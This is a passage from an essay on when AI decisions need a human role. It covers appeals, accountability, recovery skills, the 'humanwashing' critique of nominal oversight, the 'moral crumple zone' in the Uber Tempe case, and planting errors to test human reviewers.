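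A human role may also be needed so that people can contest a decision. Someone whose claim for benefits fails may want a person to hear her reasons, including facts that no form asked for. The organisation could provide this without putting a person in every decision, by letting the model decide and having people hear appeals. If one in 25 of 10,000 applicants a year appealed and each appeal took an hour, appeals would take 400 hours a year, compared with 1,100 for a person in every decision. But appeals correct only the errors that people notice. They can correct a false alarm about a tumour, but a patient whose tumour the model missed doesn't know that there is anything to contest.

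Another is responsibility. Marot and colleagues, who worked for the French grid operator, wrote in 2020 that only people could reasonably provide the coordination and accountability that running a power grid demands. Models have improved much since then, but greater accuracy doesn't by itself determine who is accountable for a blackout. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that decisions in a major crisis involve trade-offs for which someone must be politically and legally accountable. Again, that person need not decide each case and could instead be responsible for the cut-off, the floor and the decision to keep using the model.

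Of the reasons to require a human role, recovery is the closest to ordinary performance. People who still do some of the work can take over when the model fails, and Sharma and Pursiainen think people are better at improvising when events don't resemble anything in the training data. In the invented case, this reduces misses in the worst year from 560 to 138. An average over normal years doesn't capture this benefit, but a minimum standard for the worst year does. The benefit depends on people keeping their skills. Example safety requirements from the University of York would have hospitals teach core clinical skills, as well as the system's limits, to clinicians who supervise AI.

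Some people also prefer to deal with a person. Afroogh and colleagues note that patients often value the human contact and emotional support of doctors and nurses even when an AI system's diagnoses are as good or better. This is a good reason to have a nurse explain a result, but a weak reason to let the nurse overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

### When the human role is only nominal

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing* (a title modelled on "greenwashing"), argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without describing anything the person does. They draw on Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight assume, without evidence, that people can provide it effectively. He says the rules can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid answering for the harm by pointing to the person who reviews it.

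A nominal human role can even reduce people's rights. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". If Team B decided on loans, the 7,000 applicants whose cases the model handled alone might have those protections. An organisation that paid someone to click "approve" on each case could try to argue that the protections no longer applied. The EU's highest court made that argument harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

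The person in such a role may also take the blame for the machine's failures. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly at fault because she had neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that required constant attention to a car that seldom needed it, and had then removed the second person who might have noticed.

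Britain's Act deals with part of this problem. While an authorised car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for it. That person must still respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

Whether a role is nominal is partly an empirical question. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to study what people who supervise AI can see, when they can intervene, how often they override it and whether this has any effect. An organisation could also plant errors in the model's output, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. If the invented organisation planted 100 wrong answers a year and the person stopped 90 of them, her role would be a real safeguard. If she stopped only ten, the organisation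 could not count on her to keep it above the minimum standard, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the errors she missed.
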